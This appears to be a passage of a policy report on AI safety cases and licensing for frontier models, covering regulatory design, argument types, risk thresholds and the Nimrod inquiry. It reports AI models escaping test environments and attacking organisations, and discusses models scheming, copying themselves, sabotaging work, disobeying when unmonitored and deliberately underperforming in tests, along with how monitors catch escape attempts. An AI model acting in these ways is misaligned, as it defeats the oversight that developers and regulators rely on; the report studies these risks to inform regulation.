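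They are also undecided about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies may find it easier to lobby officials who are writing a rule than to influence the review of one document. But a review leaves more room for undue favours, and officials who never have to write rules may rely on companies for most of what they know about safety. Capture of the review process seems more worrying, because critics can at least read a rule that lobbyists have weakened.

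### When safety cases are the better choice

Buhl and colleagues think the better approach depends on the industry. They list conditions that favour safety cases and estimate how far each applied to frontier AI in 2024.

| Condition | Why it favours safety cases | Did it hold in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cannot say which precise actions would make the risk acceptable | Rules might demand too little or the wrong things | Likely, because the systems were new, general-purpose and poorly understood |
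| Developers know much more than the regulator | Developers are better placed to find adequate methods | Likely, although governments had set up institutes to catch up |
| The activity is very risky | The extra cost to developers is more likely to be worthwhile | Possibly; experts disagreed, but high risk from future systems was hard to rule out |
| The law covers few developers | Reviews cost less in total and can be quicker and more thorough | Likely, but it was unclear whether this would last |
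| Those developers are wealthy | They can bear the cost and the legal uncertainty | Likely, because frontier development was so expensive |

They add that safety cases have an advantage where rules are hard to change. Legislation usually takes the longest to update, but voluntary standards can also be slow if many groups have to agree on them.

The first three conditions held at least as well in 2026. AISI was still warning in November that existing safety methods had significant limitations, so a regulator would have struggled to list sufficient ones. Developers still knew more about their unreleased models than anyone else. High risk had become more plausible after some of OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

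The conditions that developers be few and wealthy are less likely to hold. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier firms in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on a system. They noted that other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, had already copied the approach behind o1. Capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now come from a wider group of developers.

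Whether this changes the comparison depends on which models the law covers. If it covers only models that match the most capable ones available, the number of developers stays small and a regulator could read every safety case properly. If it covers every model above a fixed level of capability, it applies to more developers each year, including some with little money and some in other countries.

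Legislators can also deliberately keep the group of regulated companies small. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computation, and California already reserves most of SB 53's demanding duties for developers with high revenue. This ensures that the companies covered can afford to write safety cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that obligations match both the risk and the resources of the organisation, but a small company that publishes a dangerous model may do as much harm as a large one, and a spending threshold would exempt it.

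Safety cases are also harder to write for open-weight models. The developer can never recall the model, so the original safety case has to cover every later improvement that users might make. A small company would have fewer people to write it.

### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Schuett and colleagues consider how a whole set of AI regulations should develop. They treat principles and rules as the ends of a spectrum, and legislators can choose a different point on it for each requirement. Their paper largely agrees with the later one by Buhl and colleagues, unsurprisingly, since Schuett, Anderljung and Leonie Koessler co-wrote both.

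The chapter applies this idea to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. Requirements to report information can already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold information. Security requirements belong somewhere in the middle, because AI companies face some unfamiliar attacks but national security experts know a lot about protecting secrets. Requirements for capability evaluations should stay abstract for now because best practices do not yet exist.

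For the early years, the chapter recommends that governments:

- require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level
- make sure that regulators and independent bodies closely supervise how developers do this
- urgently build up the regulator's expertise

The requirements would probably become more specific as good practices emerged and officials learned to recognise them.

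Schuett and colleagues suggest making safety cases part of supervision by requiring one before deployment, because a regulator cannot check whether risk is "acceptable" until the developer has explained what it did and why that was enough. They would combine this requirement with powers to investigate, and they consider placing some officials permanently in developers' offices. After reading a number of cases, the regulator could see which methods repeatedly withstand criticism and turn those into rules.

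This approach depends largely on regulators finding it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. That is plausible for finding mistakes. METR, for example, found gaps in Anthropic's risk reports without designing a better safety programme. Approving a safety case is harder, because the reviewer needs some idea of what adequate safeguards would look like, and an official who had one could probably write at least part of the rule. An inexperienced regulator may therefore find it easier to reject a bad safety case than to confirm that one is adequate.

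Nuclear regulation in the United States developed in the opposite direction, starting with specific rules and moving towards principles from the 1990s. By then the rules had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, and many people saw them as too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues reply that the American military developed nuclear technology first, so regulators initially knew more than the industry, which is not true of AI. That is a good reason to start AI regulation differently, but it does not show that rules should become more specific as a field matures, and the nuclear example suggests that they sometimes should not.

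*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper on British AI policy, takes up this advice by proposing principles for frontier developers and a regulator able to adapt its rules. Britain has not passed such a law. The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act sets broad duties, which the Code of Practice turned into "concrete standards", according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter, published by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

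The drafters finished the Code in July 2025, the same summer the duties were due to take effect, so they had to rely on expert judgement and consultation, without the years of supervision that Schuett and colleagues had in mind. A company can refuse to sign the Code and prove in another way that it complies with the Act. But signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which gives companies a reason to follow the Code's more specific rules. Signatories must still argue that the risk is acceptable.

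### The case for fixed rules

A company about to spend a billion dollars on a model wants to know whether it will be allowed to sell it. If the law sets a maximum score on specified tests, the company can run them itself and plan accordingly. If the law instead requires acceptable risk, the company finds out only after a reviewer has read its safety case. Schuett and colleagues assume that the largest developers can cope with this uncertainty. They are probably right, but smaller developers might not be able to.

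Fixed rules also protect companies from unequal treatment. Principles let a regulator treat a developer with a bad record more strictly, which may be sensible, but they also let the regulator favour a company with powerful friends. Journalists and competitors could more easily notice such favours if every company had to meet the same published standard.

The best reason for fixed rules may be that they are harder to bend shortly before a launch. The hypothetical developer six weeks from launch could respond to a bad score by arguing that an apprentice was too cautious a benchmark. It could not make that argument if the regulator had chosen the benchmark before anyone knew the score.

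Choosing a good benchmark is difficult, which is partly why Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with affirmative cases. Specific rules would have required less subjective judgement from the company, but only if someone had known which tests to include.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if adequate safety measures existed and officials could describe them, if universities or others could improve those measures as well as companies can, and if legal certainty were a main aim of the policy. They did not think these conditions were met overall in 2024.

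### Rules for older systems and arguments for new ones

Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit the decision to deploy a frontier system, but they would combine safety cases with rules. A regulator could write rules for fairly well understood risks, or require particular safeguards whatever the developer argues. As frontier capabilities advance, the regulator could also stop requiring safety cases for systems at older levels of capability. Developers of those systems would instead follow rules based on the best practices in earlier safety cases.

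The hypothetical model would have needed a full safety case in 2024. Once several developers had released similar models, the regulator could publish a standard set of hacking exercises, a minimum quality of scaffolding and a maximum score. Its reviewers would then have more time for systems whose dangers nobody had assessed before.

The European Code similarly exempts some models from its usual requirements. Signatories normally need independent external evaluations of their models, but they can skip these for a model they show to be "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. They may also be excused from publishing summaries of their safety documents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers show that two models are similar by comparing benchmark scores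 and features such as architecture. They usually have this information only about their own models, so the exemptions mostly help companies that already have a model on the market.

Any such system gives developers a reason to make a new model look familiar. If low scores qualify a model for the simpler rules, a developer may avoid writing a safety case by testing the model hastily. The regulator itself would have to check the classification, with good scaffolding and enough time, even if it left most other testing to the company.

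Whether old rules fit a model also depends on how it is released, not only on its capabilities. If a regulator based its rules on the safety cases of companies that offer their models through an API, the rules would probably require developers to monitor how people use their models. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because the model runs on other people's computers. The regulator would have to write separate rules for open-weight releases or ask their developers for a safety case, even when the model's capabilities were several years old.

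## How a regulator would judge a safety case submitted for approval

If a developer needs official approval, a regulator has to decide whether its safety case is good enough. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, proposes a procedure for this that covers how a developer should build the argument and how an evaluator should test it. *Affirmative safety*, by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), describes the evidence a regulator could demand. It would require developers to show that risks are low enough but gives little guidance on how to structure the argument, so the two papers complement each other.

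### Building the argument

Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. The developer describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, other software, staff and procedures. It also describes the setting, such as a chat service for 1,000 test users.
2. It lists the specific outcomes it must rule out, such as a model copying itself from the company's servers.
3. It justifies the assumptions that do not depend on the AI's behaviour, such as that outsiders cannot steal the model. Auditors could test this one by attacking the company's security.
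4. It divides the whole into small subsystems, such as one copy of a model and the program that monitors it.
5. It argues that each subsystem is unlikely to cause one of the listed outcomes alone.
6. It argues that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

The regulator would approve the deployment if the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period was below a threshold. The paper gives 0.1% as an example.

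One model for step 5 gives each of *n* subsystems an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The total risk would then be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty for a company that runs millions of copies. Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because developers can react to failed attempts. They consider a developer that withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one making a serious attempt. A catastrophe then occurs only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and the developer catches it with probability *c*, the chance that success comes first is *s* / (*s* + *c*).

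Suppose that *s* is 1% and *c* is 49%. The formula gives 2%, whereas a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success if the developer never reacted. But 2% is still well above the 0.1% threshold. To meet it, the developer would also have to show that the chance of any serious attempt during the period was below 5%, since 5% of 2% is 0.1%. The result depends heavily on the monitoring. If the developer caught only 9% of attempts, the 2% would rise to 10%.

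The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a system that fails unnoticed may learn how the monitoring works. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest giving the system some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

Step 6 can undermine the estimate from step 5. If many copies of the AI system attack at once, the developer has no time to react to the first failure. Many copies might also develop a weapon that one copy could not. The researchers suggest measuring whether 10, 100 or 1,000 copies do dangerous research better than a few, but acknowledge that large groups are much harder to assess than single systems.

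A developer could assign a probability to every claim and combine the probabilities into one figure. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that such calculations give trustworthy results in practice. Barrett and colleagues tried a related way of weighing evidence when they reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case. The method made them look at the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful. A regulator should probably read a combined figure as a summary of the developer's opinion.

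### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues explain their four types of argument by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

| Argument | Claim about the AI system | The robber | What the reviewer has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Is an infant | Whether testers found everything the system can do |
| Control | It cannot cause one under the restrictions in place | Is in jail | Whether a red team using the system's best strategies can get past the restrictions |
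| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | Does not steal | Whether good behaviour in tests will continue in use |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser considers it safe | Cannot get the diamond, according to the head of the security service | Whether the adviser is honest and at least as reliable as human experts |

They expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as systems became more capable. Inability arguments were the most practical in 2024, but a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

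A reviewer can ask for further tests when a model scores low. In the imaginary cyber case, the testers could train the model on human solutions to similar hacking exercises and then test it again. If it still failed, a hidden ability would be less likely, though the model might know a method that the human examples did not contain. The testers could also try easier exercises, because a model that failed those too would have a larger margin of safety than one that narrowly missed the apprentice's score.

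Trustworthiness is harder to establish because users collectively try far more inputs than testers can, and a few rare ones may cause terrible behaviour. A system might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to do harm. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances. Deferring to an AI adviser does not avoid the problem, because the reviewer must first accept an argument that the adviser is trustworthy.

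### The evidence developers would have to show

Wasil and colleagues want the regulator to list categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each. Their example thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

The numbers are only illustrations, and a real regulator would have to be more precise. The numbers have no time period, so a developer could not tell whether 1 in 100,000 meant per year or per model. The threshold for AI escaping human control, which could lead to human extinction, is the same as for cyber capabilities that create a major national security risk. Clymer and colleagues advise setting lower limits for worse outcomes, as aviation does.

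The developer could support its case with three kinds of technical evidence. One kind, behavioural evidence, concerns what the model does. In one experiment, a novice gives a model feedback during training, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to please the novice. People who supervise very capable models may be in the same position as the novice.

Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside the model. A regulator could give the developer 100 models that produce identical answers, including some that would disobey if their inputs suggested that nobody was monitoring them. The developer would have to identify those models from their internal workings alone.

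Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the system, and ideally includes a mathematical proof that the system will stay within certain limits. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that few such proofs existed for frontier systems and that research on models' internal workings could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Developers therefore had to rely mostly on models' behaviour, which is weak evidence if a model can tell it is being tested.

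The regulator would also look at the company itself. Good security matters because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. The regulator could assess safety culture as international teams do at nuclear plants, by watching procedures, interviewing staff and examining past decisions. An emergency plan should explain how the company would alert the government and stop a dangerous experiment. Barrett and colleagues also wanted evidence about the company. They criticised Google DeepMind's case for relying on tests of the model, because aviation and nuclear regulators never accept product tests alone.

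Wasil and colleagues give two main reasons for placing the burden of proof on developers. The first is that other dangerous industries already do so. For example, the designer of an American nuclear reactor must show that serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years. The second is that poor understanding of a system is itself a source of risk. The physicist Richard Feynman made this point after the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Earlier flights had survived erosion in the rocket seals, but nobody fully understood the erosion, so those flights did not show that the next would be safe.

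The second reason is stronger for AI, because developers cannot estimate accident rates as nuclear operators can. A regulator that acted only on clear evidence of danger would have the least power over poorly understood systems.

### An inconclusive case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a real example of inconclusive evidence. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It claimed that to cause such harm, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these.

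Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that it lacked them in real use. The reviewers did not show that the model could scheme successfully either.

If Google DeepMind had submitted this case for approval, whether it could use the model would have depended on who had the burden of proof. A regulator that could refuse only after proving the model dangerous would have had to approve the case. If the company had to prove the model safe, the regulator could have refused or asked for better evidence.

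A regulator would need to establish how the company planned to use the model before deciding how much evidence to require, because the burden of proof does not determine how much is enough. Weak support might be acceptable for a model that a few researchers use on isolated computers. Barrett and colleagues demanded more because the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use throughout a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search and Android.

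A regulator that refuses approval should also tell the developer what would change the decision. Here the regulator could have asked for more realistic tests, evidence that the model had not deliberately underperformed in testing, and the missing definition of severe harm. Without such guidance, a developer might run many more tests of the kind the regulator had already found unconvincing.

### Risk thresholds

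*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how a regulator could use a risk threshold. It would use limits on training computation only to identify models that need a closer look, because computation is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. Capability thresholds, such as the apprentice's score in the cyber example, are a better guide but still do not measure risk itself.

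A regulator could estimate a model's risk and compare it directly with the risk threshold. It could also use the risk threshold to choose a capability threshold. In the cyber example, analysts would estimate how many people want to attack power grids, how much more often they would succeed with an apprentice-level assistant, and how much damage they would do. If the estimated risk exceeded the acceptable level, a model with apprentice-level skill would need further safeguards. This would justify the capability threshold better than the developer's intuition would.

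Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds partly because these thresholds concern the harm that society cares about. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would help regulators treat cyber and biological risks consistently. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to excuse a bad result afterwards.

The main objection to a risk threshold is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the necessary information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about possible attackers and weaknesses in society's defences. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A partial remedy is to ask separate experts about each stage of an attack, such as planning or obtaining materials, so that no single expert controls the final estimate.

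Other industries set different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A developer free to choose which industry to follow could make its limit up to 100,000 times looser.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and treating them as one consideration among several. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable. For now, a developer that exceeds one might have to notify its board or the regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. The developer might also need outsiders to run further tests.

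Wasil and colleagues would make the threshold decisive, since the developer has to show that the model's risk is below it. Using the threshold only to inform the decision is more cautious and easier to defend while risk estimates are so poor. A regulator could hardly justify refusing a model with an estimated risk of 2 in 100,000 and approving one with 1 in 100,000 if either figure might be wrong by far more than the difference. But this approach protects less against excuses, because a company whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that the benefits are unusually large. Requiring an independent decision whenever a model exceeds the threshold would preserve some of that protection without treating the estimate as exact.

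### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can have a list of hazards and an independent adviser and still be almost worthless. The Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, was judged safe in a safety case from 2004–05. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel touched a hot pipe on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, examined how this happened. Haddon-Cave, who wrote it, recalled the findings in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The safety case's writers had left 40% of the risks open or without proper safeguards, including the fatal one. They had not dealt with the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel ran close to very hot pipes. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part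 in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from the review. Involving an outsider was therefore not enough. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the summary, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they came to treat the safety case as paperwork.

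AI developers could make the same mistake after several releases without a catastrophe. A regulator should therefore check for unresolved hazards first and talk to the people who run the system as well as those who wrote the case. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had listed some objections to its own argument without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. Listing the objections was better than hiding them, but a regulator could not approve a deployment on the list alone.

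Haddon-Cave warned that auditors often check whether people followed the right process instead of whether the system is safe. He also thought large, colourful diagrams of an argument could give readers too much confidence. Yet he called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted them to be shorter, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

### Confirmation bias

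Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of her main concerns was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will naturally look for reasons why it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

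The regulator may be biased too. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the problem was so serious, it did not badly affect the people who approve civil aircraft designs. The reason may be that detailed aviation standards leave less room for persuasion. If so, the problem could be worse for AI, where the developer chooses both the tests and the argument.

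Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case system, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted that confirmation bias was a real danger but said that British and Australian regulators countered it by challenging safety cases rigorously. He also thought Leveson relied too much on the Nimrod, an unusually bad example. She had claimed that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that North Sea figures did not support the claim.

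Wilkinson had a professional interest in defending a system he had helped to create, but his point about regulators is important. It also limits how far his reply applies to AI, because a country without officials able to challenge a frontier developer would lack the protection he relies on.

### Rival risk cases

To counter the bias, Clymer and colleagues propose that a group of outside experts write a risk case explaining why the system might not be safe enough. The regulator would read it alongside the safety case, putting the system "on trial". The term comes from Haddon-Cave, who used "Risk Case" as a new name for the safety case itself, not for a separate opposing document.

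The two sides would exchange arguments several times and meet in person. The researchers suggest learning from the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, which bring together outside experts, often let the public take part and hold formal votes. The government would fund the critics so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case. After approval, auditors would keep checking whether the safety case still held, and the regulator would revoke approval if new evidence invalidated the case.

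The review by Barrett and colleagues gives some idea of how a regulator would judge a safety case. They wrote three short counter-cases to try to show that the system was unsafe. These criticized Google DeepMind's use of tests, its reliance on human oversight and its lack of evidence about company processes.

They also looked for counter-examples to the company's claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and found two incidents that did not require exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

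The CrowdStrike example is a serious challenge to the claim. The Knight Capital loss is weaker evidence because it falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. A regulator would have to examine a risk case as critically as a safety case, because the people who write it can also become attached to their conclusion. But they would not have to prove that the system is dangerous. Because the burden of proof would be on the developer, the regulator could refuse approval over one serious doubt that the developer could not answer.

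Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to work out for themselves how a system could cause harm before they read the developer's analysis. Reviewers should each do this alone before the group discusses it, so that they don't all adopt the same view. This takes time, but a regulator in close contact with the developer could save some by returning an incomplete case at once.

OpenAI's written dissents are similar to risk cases, but an outside author would have less to fear from the company than an employee does.

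### Whether the review would make AI safer

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reviewed the research and called the evidence for their value "poor". The main study relied on earlier literature and interviews, and reports from successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this gap but note that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Practitioners may be right, but they have often worked with the method for years, which may bias their judgment.

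Habli and colleagues reply that most other safety activities have not passed such a test either. Major accidents are rare, and no company will build the same plant twice to compare two ways of regulating it. They think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed standards, and in which circumstances.

Some evidence points to benefits other than fewer accidents. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of British safety case rules, which found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. The review also found that some companies doubted whether the benefits justified the cost.

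For AI, the work by Barrett and colleagues shows that outsiders can find important gaps in a safety case, but not that closing those gaps prevents harm. Researchers could test reviewers more directly by giving several teams the same safety case with deliberate errors in it, providing only some of the teams with a risk case, and comparing how many errors each team found. This would show whether a regulator's reviewers could recognise a bad argument and whether a risk case helped them do it, but not whether approved systems cause fewer disasters.

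## Licences that would require proof of safety before training or deployment

A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until a public authority approves it. If frontier AI needed a licence, a developer that could not answer the reviewers' objections to its safety case could not train or release the model. Researchers, senators and campaigners proposed various kinds of licence in 2023 and 2024, but only some required safety cases. As of early December 2026, no American statute required approval, but the US government had restricted two leading models, and members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let officials block others.

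### The schemes of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered licences as one of several ways to make developers follow safety standards. They thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could instead punish developers that broke the standards, or the government could license deployment and possibly development too.

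The standards would require a thorough risk assessment, outside scrutiny of the model and continued monitoring after release. Depending on the assessed risk, the developer might release the model freely, release it with safeguards or withhold it.

The scheme would cover models that could have dangerous capabilities, even if nobody had found any, because such capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a very large amount of training computation as a first criterion for identifying these models. They acknowledge that their definition is too imprecise for a law.

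In September 2023 senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants.

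This scheme is closer to licensing a company than to approving a model. A licensed bank does not need official approval for each loan, and a developer with good programmes might similarly release a model without the government judging whether it was safe. A safety case concerns one system in one setting, so it would have no obvious place in this scheme.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, refers to safety cases by name. They wanted frontier developers to carry the burden of proof, and governments to set risk thresholds, employ experts to assess the cases and test models independently. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could evade human control.

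Bengio and colleagues also gave a political reason for safety cases. People who disagree about how powerful AI will become can accept the same requirement, because a developer can easily show that a weak system is safe, and the requirement becomes demanding only if systems become dangerous. They wanted other rules to tighten automatically in the same way when AI reached certain capability milestones.

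Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, moved towards a similar position during 2024. In their Beijing statement in March, they listed red lines, such as a system copying or improving itself without human approval, and asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. In their Venice statement in September, they asked for a high-confidence safety case before a developer deployed a model whose capabilities exceeded specified thresholds, and for independent audits of that case.

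Campaign groups proposed the most detailed licensing schemes. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill under which a new federal agency would sort AI systems by level of concern. Developers of high-concern systems would need permission both to train and to deploy them. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, from October 2024, proposed three licences: one for operating large data centres, one for training models above a computation threshold, and one for new applications that extend an approved model. The paper also called for a valid "safety justification", which has much the same purpose as a safety case.

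In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Later that year, it published a safety standards policy that called for binding standards to replace companies' promises.

| Proposal | Trigger | Stage | Authority | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Possible dangerous capabilities, with computation as a first filter | Deployment, possibly development | A government regulator | Compliance with safety standards, including a risk assessment |
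| Blumenthal and Hawley | Sophisticated general-purpose models, or high-risk uses | Company licence, with testing before deployment | A new independent oversight body | Working programmes for managing and reporting risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Exceptional capability | Development | National governments | A safety case, by name |
| Center for AI Policy | Level of concern, judged largely by computation at first | Training and deployment | A new federal agency | Adequate precautions for the system's risks |
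| International Dialogues (Venice) | Capability thresholds | Deployment | National authorities | A safety case, by name |
| ControlAI | Computation | Data centres, training and new applications | A national regulator | A safety justification |

### Approval before training

A deployment licence protects the public only if the developer can keep the finished model under control while officials consider the application. People who worry mainly about misuse can often accept that condition, because criminals cannot misuse a model before they have access to it. People who worry about loss of control find it harder to accept, because a sufficiently capable model might copy itself to outside computers or sabotage the company's work during testing, before anyone applied to release it.

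Anderljung and colleagues also considered a development licence for more ordinary reasons. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use new models internally long before customers see them. A company might never release its best model and instead sell only the inventions the model produces, in which case a deployment licence would not apply.

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* also intends the training licence to help prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, for 20 years. To prevent a system from existing, a regulator has to intervene before training, because afterwards it can only try to contain the system.

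The 2026 escapes of OpenAI's unreleased models support the case for intervening early. A regulator that licensed training could have asked OpenAI to show that its test environments would contain the models, though officials might not have found the flaw.

The main difficulty with a training licence is that nobody can test the new model before it is trained. If the law requires proof that the finished model will be safe, the licence works as a ban, because the developer can offer little beyond its plans, its security measures and tests of earlier models.

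A less demanding law could require the developer to show that it would keep the model contained during training and stop training if the model became too capable. As evidence, the developer could test its containment with a red team and commit to pausing for capability evaluations at agreed points. The regulator would then decide separately whether to allow deployment, using tests of the finished model.

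Computation doubles more than six times between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, so placing an agreed review point at every doubling would interrupt training at least six times. If each review took a month, the company would lose half a year while its computers stood idle or did other work. Reviewing at every fourfold increase would halve the number of interruptions, but the model could change much more between reviews.

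A training licence also has to use computation as its main trigger, because the regulator cannot measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. This leads to the objection that licensing would entrench the largest companies. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that training costs would keep falling until enforcement needed extreme measures. They also argued that licences would concentrate the industry in a few firms, and that if thousands of products relied on the same few models, they would share the same flaws.

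The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small companies, but this argument, which works at first, weakens as training gets more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations four years later using about 1.6 × 10^24, one sixty-fourth as many. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those that once needed a licence, while lowering it to keep up would cover more small companies every year.

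The same figures support a more modest case for licensing. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computation would need a little over two years to catch up through better efficiency alone. A licence could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, even if it could not prevent it, giving defenders time to repair vulnerable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into those defences. Licensing and defence are compatible, but a government that expected a licence to stop proliferation permanently would probably neglect the defences.

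Some suspicion about who would benefit from licences is reasonable. A company that already employs safety teams and lawyers can afford licensing more easily than a new competitor can, and Altman ran the company with the most popular chatbot when he recommended it. *Frontier AI Regulation* had several authors who worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although it warned against overregulation and did not represent their employers' views. None of this shows that the argument for licences is wrong, but legislators should not rely on those companies alone to set the threshold.

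### Approval before deployment and the comparison with drugs

Requiring proof of safety before deployment, rather than before training, has a major practical advantage because the model already exists. Reviewers can rerun the hacking exercises with better scaffolding, and a red team can attack the actual safeguards. Researchers also remain free to experiment, so an overly cautious regulator delays products without blocking the research that might make them safer. The Blumenthal and Hawley framework relied on testing before deployment, and the Venice statement requires a safety case at the same stage.

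Such licences are usually compared to drug approval, because American companies cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, identified several ways in which a simple form of approval would suit frontier AI badly.

One difficulty with such licences is that the regulated product is hard to define. Every tablet of an approved drug is the same, whereas an AI model can behave differently once a customer trains it further or connects it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide whether it had approved the trained network, the chat service or everything that customers built with them. A safety case partly addresses this problem by stating what it covers. For example, if a safety case allowed for a certain amount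 of improvement in scaffolding over a year, the regulator could make the licence expire when that allowance was used up.

Uncertainty about the possible harms is a more serious problem. A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who do not, on outcomes the researchers chose in advance. For a frontier model, experts cannot list all the important outcomes or assign credible probabilities to them. No trial can measure how often a model causes a disaster that kills 1,000 people. A regulator would have to rely on proxy tests and argument, so FDA-style approval would overstate how much the regulator knew.

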